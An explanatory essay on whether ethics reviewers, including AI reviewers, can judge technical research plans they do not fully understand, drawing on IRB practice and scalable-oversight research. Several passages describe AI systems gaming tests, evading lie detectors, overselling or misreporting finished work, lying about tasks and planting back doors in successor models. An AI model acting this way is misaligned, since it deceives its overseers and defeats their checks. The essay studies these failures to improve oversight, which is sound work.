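# Whether AI ethics reviewers can judge technical research plans beyond their expertise

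## What does an ethics reviewer of technical research have to decide?

In research ethics review, someone other than the researchers decides on ethical grounds whether a study may go ahead. The practice began with experiments on people and now extends to other work that could do harm, including the development of artificial intelligence (AI). The reviewer may be a person, a committee or an AI system. The designer is the person or AI system that devises the research plan, and normally knows more about its technical content than the reviewer.

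This difference in knowledge is the expertise gap. The gap is small when psychologists on a committee read a colleague's questionnaire study. It is much wider when lawyers, clinicians and lay members read a plan for training a large AI model, and it may be wider still when an AI system more capable than the reviewer wrote the plan. A reviewer with excellent moral judgement can still approve something harmful or block something useful if it misunderstands the research.

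### Who reviews whom

The longest-established arrangement is review by a committee of people, usually called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States and a research ethics committee in Britain. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) says that IRBs assess a study's foreseeable effects on its human subjects and pay much less attention to what others may later do with the results. IRBs were historically rare in computer science. A plan to retrain a language model may involve no human subjects, and an ordinary IRB would then have no reason to look at it. Some organisations have set up their own bodies outside the IRB system. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) lists one at Microsoft Research (2013), one at Google DeepMind (2019) and one at Stanford University (2020), and recommends that any such group include scientific experts, community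 representatives and people who know research ethics.

AI systems have begun to review human researchers' plans too. *EthicAlly* (2025) describes a prototype for the social sciences and humanities. The researcher enters a field, a country and a proposal, and Anthropic's language model Claude compares the proposal with standards such as the Belmont Report and the Declaration of Helsinki. The tool does not cover clinical research, and a notice tells users to consult their own committee as well. Google's Co-Scientist, an AI system that generates hypotheses for scientists, runs an automated safety check on each research goal a scientist enters. It then checks the hypotheses separately, even when the goal has passed (*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, 2025).

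In that second check, an AI system already reviews an AI designer's ideas, and the expertise gap could grow largest in this arrangement. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), one AI agent chooses a question and runs the study, and a model from a different company reviews the draft. The reviewing model re-runs the study, checks that the plans were in place before the results, searches for earlier work and gives a verdict with six scores. That review is technical and comes after the experiments. Ethical and safety checks can come earlier. In *SciTrace* (2026), a safety module checks an agent's experiment plan and intended tool calls for hazardous reagents, unsafe settings and misuse of equipment. *SafeScientist* (2025) also builds an ethical review into an AI research system.

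### Why keep the reviewer apart from the designer

Designers want their plans to go ahead, and when they check a plan, they tend to miss the same problems they missed when writing it. An AI designer may also be untrustworthy, which is another reason not to let it approve its own work. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the case of an untrusted AI agent that helps design a supposedly safe successor and inserts code with back doors that its users cannot detect.

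Separating review from design also divides the labour. Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposes "open agencies", in which some AI models generate many plans, others criticise and compare them, and others carry out the chosen plan in limited steps. The designers then have to explain their plans in writing, and a badly explained plan may well be rejected. Drexler adds that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", so a reviewer could be as capable as the designer.

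An AI reviewer will often be less capable than the plan's designer, partly because of cost. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, predicts that careful human oversight of every action of a powerful model will be too expensive. It describes giving much of that work to cheaper AI judges, which will typically be weaker than the systems they oversee. Trust is another reason to use a weaker reviewer, since people may have better grounds for trusting a small, familiar model than a new and powerful one. A reviewer as capable as the designer would understand more of the plan but could be less independent. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that AI agents with shared weights, training data and training processes are likely to make correlated errors, so a copy of the designer might repeat the designer's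 mistakes.

### Three judgements in one verdict

To reach a verdict on a research plan, an ethics reviewer has to make a value judgement about whether the aim is worth pursuing and whether the right people bear the risks. The reviewer also has to forecast what the plan would cause and make a technical assessment of whether the methods and safeguards do what the designer claims.

US law already expects ethics boards to make both technical and value judgments. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria for IRB approval of research* (2020) requires a board to find that the procedures are "consistent with sound research design" and do not expose subjects to unnecessary risk. This is a technical finding, and it belongs in an ethics rule because a badly designed study puts people at risk without producing knowledge. The same criteria, as they appear in the Social Security Administration's *Criteria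 for IRB approval of research*, also require risks to be reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge. To apply that requirement, a board has to forecast the risks and benefits and then make a value judgment about whether the risks are justified.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* further separates value judgments from factual ones in its design for an AI "guardrail", a system that screens another AI's actions, including the experiments it proposes. The guardrail works out the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimates the probability that an action would violate at least one of them, and rejects the action if that probability is above a threshold. The choice of rule and threshold depends on values, but the probability is a question of fact, and a system could understand the rule well and still get the probability badly wrong.

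### A plan to make a model more honest

Suppose a designer proposes to make a company's next AI model more honest by testing its honesty during training and rewarding high scores. A reviewer who considered only values would approve the plan, because few people would object to the aim, the experiment puts no volunteers at risk, and everyone who uses the model stands to gain.

The test may reward only the appearance of honesty. Training would then produce a model that looks honest to its examiners but deceives people elsewhere. This would be worse than leaving the model alone, since the company would trust it more because of its score.

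Let *p* be the probability that the test measures honesty, *b* the good the plan does if it does, and *h* the harm the plan does if it doesn't. On balance, the plan is worth approving when *pb* > (1 − *p*)*h*, or equivalently when *p* > *h*/(*b* + *h*). Moral reflection helps the reviewer compare *b* with *h*. If the harm would be four times as great as the good, for example, the reviewer should want *p* to be above 0.8. But estimating *p* requires knowledge of honesty tests. Two reviewers with identical values will reach opposite verdicts if one puts *p* at 0.9 and the other at 0.5, and they need that knowledge to tell who is right. A reviewer who admits ignorance can make the moral choice to insist on a wider margin of safety, but a wider margin stops good plans as well as bad ones.

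Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that many supposed honesty tests measure accuracy, meaning whether a model's beliefs are true. A designer who rewarded a model for scoring well on such a test would be rewarding knowledge rather than honesty. Lying means saying something that contradicts your own belief so that the listener will accept it. To test for this, Ren and colleagues put models under pressure to make a false statement, asked them neutral questions on the same point to find out what they believed, and compared the answers. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but, if anything, less honest (−0.60).

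The reviewer still has work to do after the switch to MASK, the better test. MASK covers false statements but not deception by silence. It also doesn't count evasive answers as lies, and its honesty score is one minus the rate of lying, so a model that learned to dodge every awkward question would get a perfect score. This flaw, which a reviewer's moral education would not reveal, is harmless while researchers use the test only for measurement but becomes serious once they use the score as a reward.

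There is also evidence that a model's behaviour on honesty tests can depend on what it expects the grader to reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of an OpenAI model saved at different points in its training and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy's implied the reverse. In one evaluation, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then cannot complete its task without that tool. The two copies of the early version behaved much alike, but the copies of the late version differed a good deal, depending on what they had read about the grader. These versions had received no safety training, so the size of the effect may not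 carry over to released models. Still, this dependence on the grader is the failure that would make the honesty plan harmful, and a good test score would hide it.

### Supervising a system that knows more

AI researchers call the general form of this difficulty scalable oversight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced it as a problem of limited time for supervision. In the paper's example, an office-cleaning robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. The robot's owners could easily tell it which is which, but they cannot answer a question about every object, so it has to learn from infrequent checks and from signals that are easier to obtain. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) shifted the emphasis to competence, defining the problem as supervising systems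 that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. More time would be enough for the robot's owners, but it might not be enough for a reviewer who cannot follow the plan. The term now also covers the methods proposed for such supervision.

Testing whether a method works requires ground truth, meaning right answers known independently of the reviewer. Bowman and colleagues recommend experiments in which non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts only score the result at the end. Their own trial used exam-style questions with known answers instead of expert scoring, and people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) later reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and suggested that part of the gain on the factual questions may have come from people answering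 the questions they knew and deferring to the assistant on the rest. A reviewer who does that adds nothing on the points where the designer knows more.

The honesty plan can't be checked the way a computer can check a proof, because competent experts may disagree about whether a test captures honesty. Bowkis and colleagues note that researchers cannot safely put an advanced model in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so researchers rely on indirect measures, including honesty tests, and have to judge what the results mean.

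A supervisor's mistakes matter more when developers use its judgements to train other systems. In the usual method, people or AI judges compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a score *R*. A common formula sets the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B at exp(*R*<sub>A</sub>) / (exp(*R*<sub>A</sub>) + exp(*R*<sub>B</sub>)), so the answer with the higher score is more likely to be preferred. The reward model can score far more answers than any judge could read, and developers use its scores to train the main model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. If the judges systematically prefer a certain kind of fluent but false answer, the reward model will score such answers highly and the main model will learn to produce them.

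Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tried a version of the honesty plan on small language models. They trained a lie detector on a model's internal activity and used it to help label answers as better or worse. A truthful answer scored 1 point, a caught lie −1, and a missed lie 2, because the simulated judges gave higher ratings to lies they failed to notice. Lying at random scores higher on average than telling the truth only if the detector catches fewer than a third of the lies, but a model that learns which lies the detector misses can score much higher than one that lies at random.

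The results depended on details that a non-specialist would probably skip. When the model generated its own answers during training, and so could explore, it could end up deceiving in more than 85% of cases while evading the detector. With a sufficiently accurate detector, or a strong enough penalty for drifting from the original model, the same procedure produced honest models. A different algorithm, which learns from a fixed set of labelled pairs, kept deception below 25% at realistic levels of detector accuracy. A detector that is accurate on familiar examples may also do poorly on new ones. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) found that on unfamiliar kinds of cases, its specially trained detectors barely beat models that had simply been instructed to spot lies. These versions of the plan all have the same aim and could share the same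 one-page summary. To tell which would produce honest models and which would produce better liars, a reviewer would have to ask about the training algorithm, the size of the penalty and the detector's error rate on new cases, and understand the answers.

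## Is checking a research plan easier than devising one?

An ethics reviewer could judge plans outside their expertise if judging a plan took much less knowledge than writing one. Jan Leike made the best-known case that it does in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), when he led alignment work at OpenAI. He wanted AI systems to carry out most alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. He thought this was practical because he believed evaluation is easier than generation. People could then spend their time checking research that they could not have produced themselves, or not as quickly.

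Leike drew on many fields to argue that checking work is easier than producing it. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Football spectators can see who is winning, though few could play at that level. Shoppers compare phones they could never build, and managers assess a year's work in much less than a year.

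His example from academic research is the closest to ethics review. At NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, separate committees judged the same papers. Writing such a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet the committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²), and committees that agree may both be wrong. The reviewers also had finished papers with results, whereas an ethics reviewer has to decide before there are any.

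Leike named exceptions to the idea that checking work is easier than producing it. It is easier to write your signature than to tell whether a given scribble is yours. Buyers of food supplements have no laboratory, so they can't tell whether a pill contains what the label claims, and many poor products are sold. He also warned that work designed to fool the checker may be much harder to judge than honest work. For example, a malicious designer could plant a back door in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in its training. A reviewer who didn't know of this trick would miss the back door when reading the training code.

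AI systems may help reviewers find flaws. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) describes a language model that writes a large program and a second model that looks for bugs in it. If the second model identifies a line and gives an input that makes it fail, a person can confirm the bug far more easily than they could have found it. This helps a reviewer reject a bad plan, because one serious flaw that someone can point to is enough. This is less help in approving a plan, because the reviewer has to conclude that the plan has no serious flaws, and no single line can show that.

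### A result that is quick to check

A mathematical result of July 2026 shows how much easier it can be to check an answer than to find it. The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant describes how a map stretches space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, points close to each other always land in different places. The conjecture was that no two points, however far apart, could then land in the same place, so the map would have an inverse.

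Monash Lens reported in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found a counterexample with the company's model Fable 5. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, wrote it out in full. With *x*, *y* and *z* for the three variables, the map is:

*F*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = ((1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*), *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*), 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*)

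Its determinant is −2 everywhere, as a short calculation confirms. But the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the first point, nearly every term vanishes, leaving −1/4 and two zeros. At the second, the first coordinate is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two are zero. Anyone who remembers school algebra can do this part of the check.

Finding the map was much harder. Polynomials of this degree could give a determinant with 1,329 non-constant terms, which all have to cancel, and each of the three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find such a map. Nobody has to trust Alpöge or Fable to accept the result. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed it with the proof-checking program Isabelle,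 in an entry dated 20 July, the day of the announcement. Checkers also don't need to understand why the map works. Tao wrote a long explanation of it and still had no fully satisfying geometric reason for one step.

Checking mathematics isn't always this easy. In 2004 Carolyn Dean proposed a proof that the conjecture holds for two variables. Melvin Hochster, another mathematician, spent about a hundred hours on the argument and, as Wikipedia's *Talk:Jacobian conjecture* records, vouched for it. Mathematicians later found a flaw, and the two-variable case was still open in July 2026. Dean's argument was harder to check than Alpöge's single map because it had to rule out every possible counterexample in two variables, and one bad step was enough to invalidate it.

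A reviewer who approves a research plan is closer to Hochster's position, because approval also means ruling things out. But Hochster had every step of the argument on paper, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. Nobody knows how to list all the possible effects of a research plan in a form that a computer could check.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Alignment researchers call tasks like checking the counterexample crisp and tasks like judging the plan fuzzy. Leike wrote about the distinction in 2024 on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, and Bowkis and colleagues build on it. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree, for instance about what a research paper implies.

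*Benchmarking Real Work* (2026) points out that a task can be fuzzy because its goal is unclear or because it is hard to check whether anyone has reached it. An ethics reviewer often faces both difficulties, since a committee may be unsure how much risk to accept and how much risk there is. The essay adds that fuzzy tasks are hard to grade, so they seldom appear in benchmarks. High benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that an AI system would judge research plans well.

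Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though they would struggle to write exact rules for doing so. Bowkis and colleagues worry about a narrower class they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgement is systematically flawed. Consulting more reviewers helps if their mistakes are random, because the mistakes tend to cancel out, but not if they all make the same mistake. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, and polling more of them in 1880 would have produced the same answer. They abandoned the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905.

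The honesty plan, in which a company would reward its next model for high scores on an honesty test, has crisp and fuzzy parts. A reviewer with some programming skill can check that the training code matches the written plan. Whether the test measures honesty is a fuzzy question, and Bowkis and colleagues consider this kind of judgement hard to supervise.

Some work that looks crisp also contains fuzzy decisions. An AI agent that tests another model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, set up the situations and interpret what happens. A reviewer who checks only that the code runs will miss these choices. AIs that design research may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make, so reviewers may not think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals to the model that it is being tested. Training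 these AIs to win human approval could make this worse by favouring the errors that reviewers miss.

### Judging a plan before the results exist

Leike left open how much easier evaluation is without feedback from the real world. He asked whether code is still easier to check than to write if the checker must not run it, for example because it might contain something dangerous. He thought it might be easier to rewrite such a program from scratch than to find a hidden flaw in it. Ethics reviewers have much the same problem, since they can't run the full experiment before deciding whether to allow it.

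How much this matters depends on what else the reviewer can use to check the plan. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. Experiments can test some claims, and formal methods such as mathematical proof can test others. He calls both kinds of work "normal science" and thinks people have a fairly good record of judging it. Judging is easier still when researchers only have to improve a number, such as a model's accuracy in predicting text. He calls the rest "conceptual research", which people can assess only by thinking and arguing about it. His examples include philosophy, predictions about the future and some political debates, all areas where disagreements tend to last.

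Carlsmith classifies research as conceptual by how people check it, whatever kind of thinking went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test it with mathematics and experiments.

An ethics verdict usually depends on all of these. For the honesty plan, a mathematician could check the formula for the reward, and a small experiment could show whether training raises the score. Reviewers would also have to predict how the finished model would behave among millions of users. Carlsmith says that predictions in general have a true answer, but nobody knows it when the decision is due. Whether the likely benefit justifies the risk is an ethical question, and people have a weaker record of settling those.

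Carlsmith is nonetheless fairly hopeful about alignment research. Much of it is experimental, and researchers can run experiments on AI models quickly and inspect their internal workings directly. He suggests having AI systems do much of this experimental work first, and using it to develop better ways of checking conceptual research. He also expects companies to invest in evaluation because they need it for profitable work such as medical research. But he accepts that a safety case, the argument that a system is safe enough to use, is partly conceptual. Someone has to combine the separate findings into one risk assessment, and the findings may share a hidden error.

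### Looking at where the plan came from

A reviewer who can't follow a plan can still ask who or what produced it, and how. Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation, as opposed to output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself. For example, you could judge a string theory textbook by trying to follow the physics, or by looking into the authors' reputations and the peer review.

Most real judgements mix the two. In another of his examples, a detective believes a suspect's detailed and consistent alibi, partly because of the detail and partly because the suspect seems unlikely to be able to invent such a story. A superintelligent suspect could invent it easily, so the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a clear and persuasive research plan is less reassuring when its designer could argue clearly and persuasively for almost anything.

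Reviewers can often rely on a human designer's track record and have good reasons to think the designer is trying to do honest work. Carlsmith notes that such evidence may be harder to get for AI systems, and some of what exists is discouraging. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on harder and larger tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5, which has since been superseded, lied about completing impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. Developers can look for better evidence by studying how a system behaves on problems people can check, or by inspecting its internal workings for signs of deception.

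Even with such help, a reviewer may know too little to judge a plan. Carlsmith doubts that a giant team of average online crowd workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if someone split the task into small parts and AI systems debated the relevant points for them. Those workers would probably find it easier to judge string theory than to invent it, but they still couldn't judge it well. Leike's principle is only that checking is easier than devising, so it can hold even when a reviewer can do neither.

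### Why trial and error may not correct the mistakes

Science has progressed despite much bad judgement. Bowkis and colleagues credit repeated testing, in which researchers build on an idea, find that it fails and revise it. This works well in physics but less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify.

They argue that alignment research cannot rely on this process, because the most important test is unsafe to run. In their scenario, each generation of AI agents helps people assess whether the next is safe. If an assessment is too optimistic, a company deploys a misaligned model before anyone has found the error, and the first clear evidence of the mistake could be a catastrophe. The misaligned model would also help assess its successor. Carlsmith draws a similar contrast with ordinary AI development, where a failed training run wastes time and money but the team can try again,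 whereas there may be no second attempt after a failure in a safety case.

Researchers can still do plenty of useful trial and error before that point by trying their methods on weaker models. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, for example because a model's intentions appear in its written reasoning. Leike was optimistic in 2022 partly because of this kind of work. He wanted researchers to build a basic system, find a rough measure of progress and improve the system step by step, replacing the measure when it stopped being useful. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026) he still thought the problem "increasingly looks solvable", though he also listed models that had lied or cheated on tests.

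The two sides can therefore agree about small experiments but disagree about how much can be learned from them about more capable systems. A reviewer faces the same question when a designer offers a successful pilot study as evidence. The pilot is reassuring only if the problems that would make the full project fail could also have shown up in the pilot.

### Can a client judge an expert?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth doubts that people can safely hand over work they don't understand. He compares people who do this to the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain the problem, but the client leaves thinking the job is possible in principle.

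Wentworth expects a client's ignorance to cause trouble at every stage. It takes some expertise to recognise an expert, so the client may hire a fraud or someone equally confused. A client who does find a good expert may misunderstand the answers. The client may also never notice that anything has gone wrong, and so never correct it. This differs from the obstacle that Bowkis and colleagues describe, where evidence of a mistake arrives too late.

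In his example from AI, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a proposed action. Researchers inspect the model's workings and correctly report that it is not trying to deceive anyone, because it is only predicting which words usually follow such a question. Their boss decides to trust the answer, even though those words have no particular connection to whether the action would turn out well. The boss was right to ask about deception but didn't know enough to ask anything else.

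Critics reply that non-experts often work productively with experts. No one person could design a modern airliner, yet companies build airliners that fly. A customer can tell whether a phone makes calls without knowing how it works, and a government that could not design a rocket can still see whether astronauts have landed on the Moon. The people who would use an AI system's alignment ideas are also mostly AI researchers, who know far more than the client in the sketch. In a 2022 essay, Leike adds that if nobody could recognise good alignment research, purely human research would have the same problem, because whoever found a solution could not convince anyone else to use it.

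Wentworth agrees that outsourcing often works, but he thinks this is mainly because the work is standardised and other experts notice mistakes. Placebos easily fool patients, for instance, but other doctors have some idea of what should work. Results tend to be worse when the work is new and the client knows little about it. Wentworth's uncle, who is in the septic business, hired someone to make an app to track customers and got a slow, buggy one. One critic objected that people can see that an app is slow without knowing programming. Wentworth agreed, but replied that his uncle still couldn't tell which programmer would do better and couldn't afford to keep buying apps until he found out. In response to the worry that human research would be equally hopeless, Wentworth says that people can learn. He advises them to study alignment before delegating it, and expects even partial understanding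 to help.

In most of the critics' examples, the customer judges a finished product. The mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 are another such example, since people who had no idea how to make a vaccine could learn from a conventional trial that these worked. But ethics committees had to approve the trials before anyone had the results.

A reviewer can safely rely on a designer who knows more only if serious flaws become visible in time to stop the work, either to the reviewer or to other experts whom the reviewer can identify and has good reason to trust. Wentworth's objection holds only if important plans often fail in ways that the reviewer wouldn't recognise, and the reviewer can't tell which experts would. Sometimes a little knowledge determines whether the reviewer notices a flaw. For example, a reviewer of the honesty plan who knew enough to ask how the MASK test scores evasive answers could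 spot the loophole and send the plan back before training began.

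## How have human ethics committees coped with research outside their fields?

Human ethics committees have always had to judge some research that none of their members knows well. Bruce Gordon, who chairs the IRBs at the University of Nebraska Medical Center, says that a board with an expert on every topic it might see would end up with 147 members (Kusterbeck, 2026, *Research Ethics Boards/IRBs May Have Gaps in Expertise*).

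US rules require much less. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB membership* (2020), a board needs at least five members with varied backgrounds, including at least one mainly concerned with science, one mainly concerned with something else, and one with no other connection to the institution. Together they must know enough to review the kinds of research the institution commonly does. For anything beyond that, the board may choose to invite outside experts, who can advise but not vote. It therefore has to notice when it needs help.

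Under another rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, a board weighing risks against benefits should leave out "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. The same paragraph allows a board to count important knowledge from a study as a benefit, but not to count harm that people may later do with that knowledge as a risk. In the honesty plan, the harm would come after the research, once people used the model, so a board that followed this rule would have little reason to consider that harm even if the plan came before it.

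### How often boards lack the knowledge they need

*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) found 38 empirical studies of who sits on ethics boards and what they know, 21 of which dealt with scientific expertise. Only a minority of those 21 reported that boards lacked expertise in general. Most of the problems concerned research that was unfamiliar to the board or unusually complex, such as neuroscience and data science. The evidence comes mainly from surveys and interviews, so it shows more about how people rate boards than about how good the boards' decisions are. The search dates from February 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Direct measurements of what board members know about AI are still hard to find.

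*Challenges of Conducting Risk‐Benefit Analysis of Early Phase Clinical Trials* reports a survey of IRB leaders. Of the 130 who said their boards reviewed neurological trials, 27 said no member had expertise in neurological diseases. Those boards may have consulted outside experts. Tumilty and colleagues report that such experts help when boards use them, but found little evidence on how often boards do so.

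Boards can find it difficult to get a consultant. When Gordon inspects other boards, he asks how they would review a trial in paediatric neuro-ophthalmology, and hopes they would say they'd bring in a specialist. But a town may have only one such specialist, who could well be running the trial. A small board that meets once a month may not know whom to ask.

Some reviewers don't realise they need help. Thomas Harter, who chairs the IRB at Emplify Health-Gundersen, blames most inconsistency between boards on people who think they can review a protocol when the science is beyond them. As a remedy, Harter's board invites the researchers to its meeting, summarises their plan and asks, "What did we get wrong?" (Kusterbeck, 2025, *IRBs Inconsistently Assess Scientific Merit*). This should clear up honest misunderstandings, but it relies on researchers to correct mistakes that work in their favour.

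Members who don't understand a whole plan can still review the parts they do understand. Tumilty and colleagues found that most non-scientists on boards concentrate on the consent form and rely heavily on the scientists for the rest. Whole boards may also concentrate on consent forms. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* cites a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 reviews by 20 panels at large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases, but in half of the reviews they never compared the study's risks with its benefits. Lack of knowledge can't fully explain this, since the panels also criticised research designs fairly often.

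In *Flying Blind*, Shum, Hey and colleagues (2024) checked whether ethics boards get any guidance on judging the science of clinical trials. They searched the manuals, checklists and templates of 35 US institutions for relevant keywords, counting even a bare mention. Of these institutions, 63% mentioned randomisation, 53% mentioned blinding (hiding who gets which treatment), and only 10% mentioned anything about controlling for confounders, the outside factors that can distort a comparison. Randomisation is itself the main protection against confounders, which makes the 10% figure less alarming, but more than a third of the institutions didn't mention randomisation.

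Michael Wilkes, a co-author of the study, told Kusterbeck that often "no one is examining the science behind a proposed clinical trial". A keyword search can't show that, because a board with a good statistician may need no written guidance. But Shum and colleagues also cite earlier interviews in which some IRB members said they ignored scientific merit and others said they didn't feel qualified to judge it.

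### One plan, twelve committees

Researchers can also test committees by sending the same plan to several of them. For *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016) submitted one application to 12 British committees, whose members didn't know that the others had it too. The trial would compare stopping premature babies' milk feeds during a blood transfusion with continuing them, both of which are common practice. Babies would take part unless their parents opted out, and all the data would come from existing electronic records.

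Nine committees approved the trial, and three rejected it because it used opt-out consent. One of the three called this "recruitment without consent" and refused without any correspondence. Another committee at first thought the opt-out approach unethical, but changed its mind after the researchers sent more evidence.

Six of the 12 committees specialised in research involving children. One of those six rejected the trial, as did two of the other six, but these numbers are too small to show whether expertise made a difference. The committees disagreed mostly about what researchers owe to parents, and knowledge of newborn medicine wouldn't settle that question. All 12 accepted the use of electronic records, but they may have done so because they judged that part of the design sound or because they didn't look at it closely.

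Ten committees objected to the information sheet's questionable suggestion that babies outside the trial might face more risk than babies in it. The researchers replaced it with a vaguer sentence about possible benefits.

Boards sometimes agree completely. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* describes a study at 14 hospitals, 13 of which arranged their own review of the same protocol. Every board approved it without changes. But neither this protocol nor the British one contained a planted flaw, so the results don't show how often committees approve a bad plan.

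### The Linux experiment

Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota studied whether an attacker could slip security flaws into Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet. Maintainers check each proposed change to the kernel, the core of the system. Wu and Lu sent them changes that looked like small fixes but would have introduced flaws, and didn't tell them it was an experiment. The researchers said they warned the maintainers before anyone could add the flawed code to Linux. The university's ethics board (IRB) decided the work was not human research. In April 2021 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, banned contributions from the university, and the researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

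The board's problem was officially one of jurisdiction, since the federal rules cover research in which investigators gather information about living people, and Wu and Lu said they were studying the process for checking changes. If the board accepted that description, it had no reason under the rules to consider the maintainers' time or the safety of people who use Linux.

But the board had to understand the experiment to decide whether it had jurisdiction. Someone familiar with kernel development would know that it consists largely of people reading one another's code, and that the experiment depended on deceiving those people. A lack of expertise could therefore have led the board to conclude that it had no jurisdiction. The members may also have understood all this and read the definition narrowly.

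Researchers who measure the internet describe a similar problem. An interviewee in *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025) recalled a study that tested for website censorship by making people's browsers try to open blocked sites. This could endanger those people if they lived under a repressive government. The interviewee said the board looked for the risks it knew from psychology experiments and found none. Another interviewee said that even specialists have trouble judging such studies, so adding an expert to the board might not have been enough.

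Researchers can also take advantage of a board's ignorance. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) reports that most boards lack the expertise to advise on more technical designs and usually don't review them in detail. One interviewee had seen researchers give a board as little information as possible to get an easy approval. Incentives cause this problem, but withholding information works best on reviewers who don't know what to ask.

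Emory University now sorts AI studies before they reach its institutional review board (IRB). *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research* (Huang, 2026) explains that researchers fill in a form about their use of AI, and studies that raise serious concerns go to a human AI expert who advises the board. The board's remit stays the same. In the personal view of Huang, a radiology researcher who reviews for the IRB, a study of a chatbot that gives participants unscripted advice about a cancer diagnosis would need the expert. A study of a fixed model that outlines tumours on old scans wouldn't, because the model's errors can't affect the people in the study.

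### Reviewing a project before the money arrives

Stanford University created its Ethics and Society Review to cover the harms to society that IRBs leave out. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes its first year. Researchers who apply to a large AI grant programme at the university must also submit a short statement describing their project's risks to society and how they will reduce them. The programme first chooses the proposals it would like to fund. At least two panel members then read each one, including someone from the project's broad field and someone with a different perspective. The panel drew on nine departments, among them computer science, medicine, anthropology and philosophy. The programme makes the final decision but releases no money until the review is complete.

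The panel reviewed 41 proposals that year. It asked for a further response on all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones, and in the end it supported them all. On 26 of the small projects, panel members raised a risk that the researchers hadn't mentioned.

One of the large projects was an AI tutor. The panel pointed out that if the tutor learned to maximise long-term engagement, it might focus on the students who were easiest to keep and neglect the groups most likely to drop out, often students from poorer families. As with the honesty plan, a good score could hide the harm, and a reviewer had to know something about both machine learning and schools to notice it. The team promised to test the tutor with diverse groups and consult experts on educational equity, and the panel accepted.

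Researchers from 23 of the small projects answered a survey, and 58% of them said the process had influenced the design of their research. All were willing to go through it again. In interviews covering 15 projects, four people could name a specific change. One team was considering rebuilding its whole project around privacy. Another researcher might have changed how the team collected data, but the team had already collected it. These are the researchers' own accounts, and a few of them had chosen the grant programme because of the ethics review, so the results may overstate how effective the review was.

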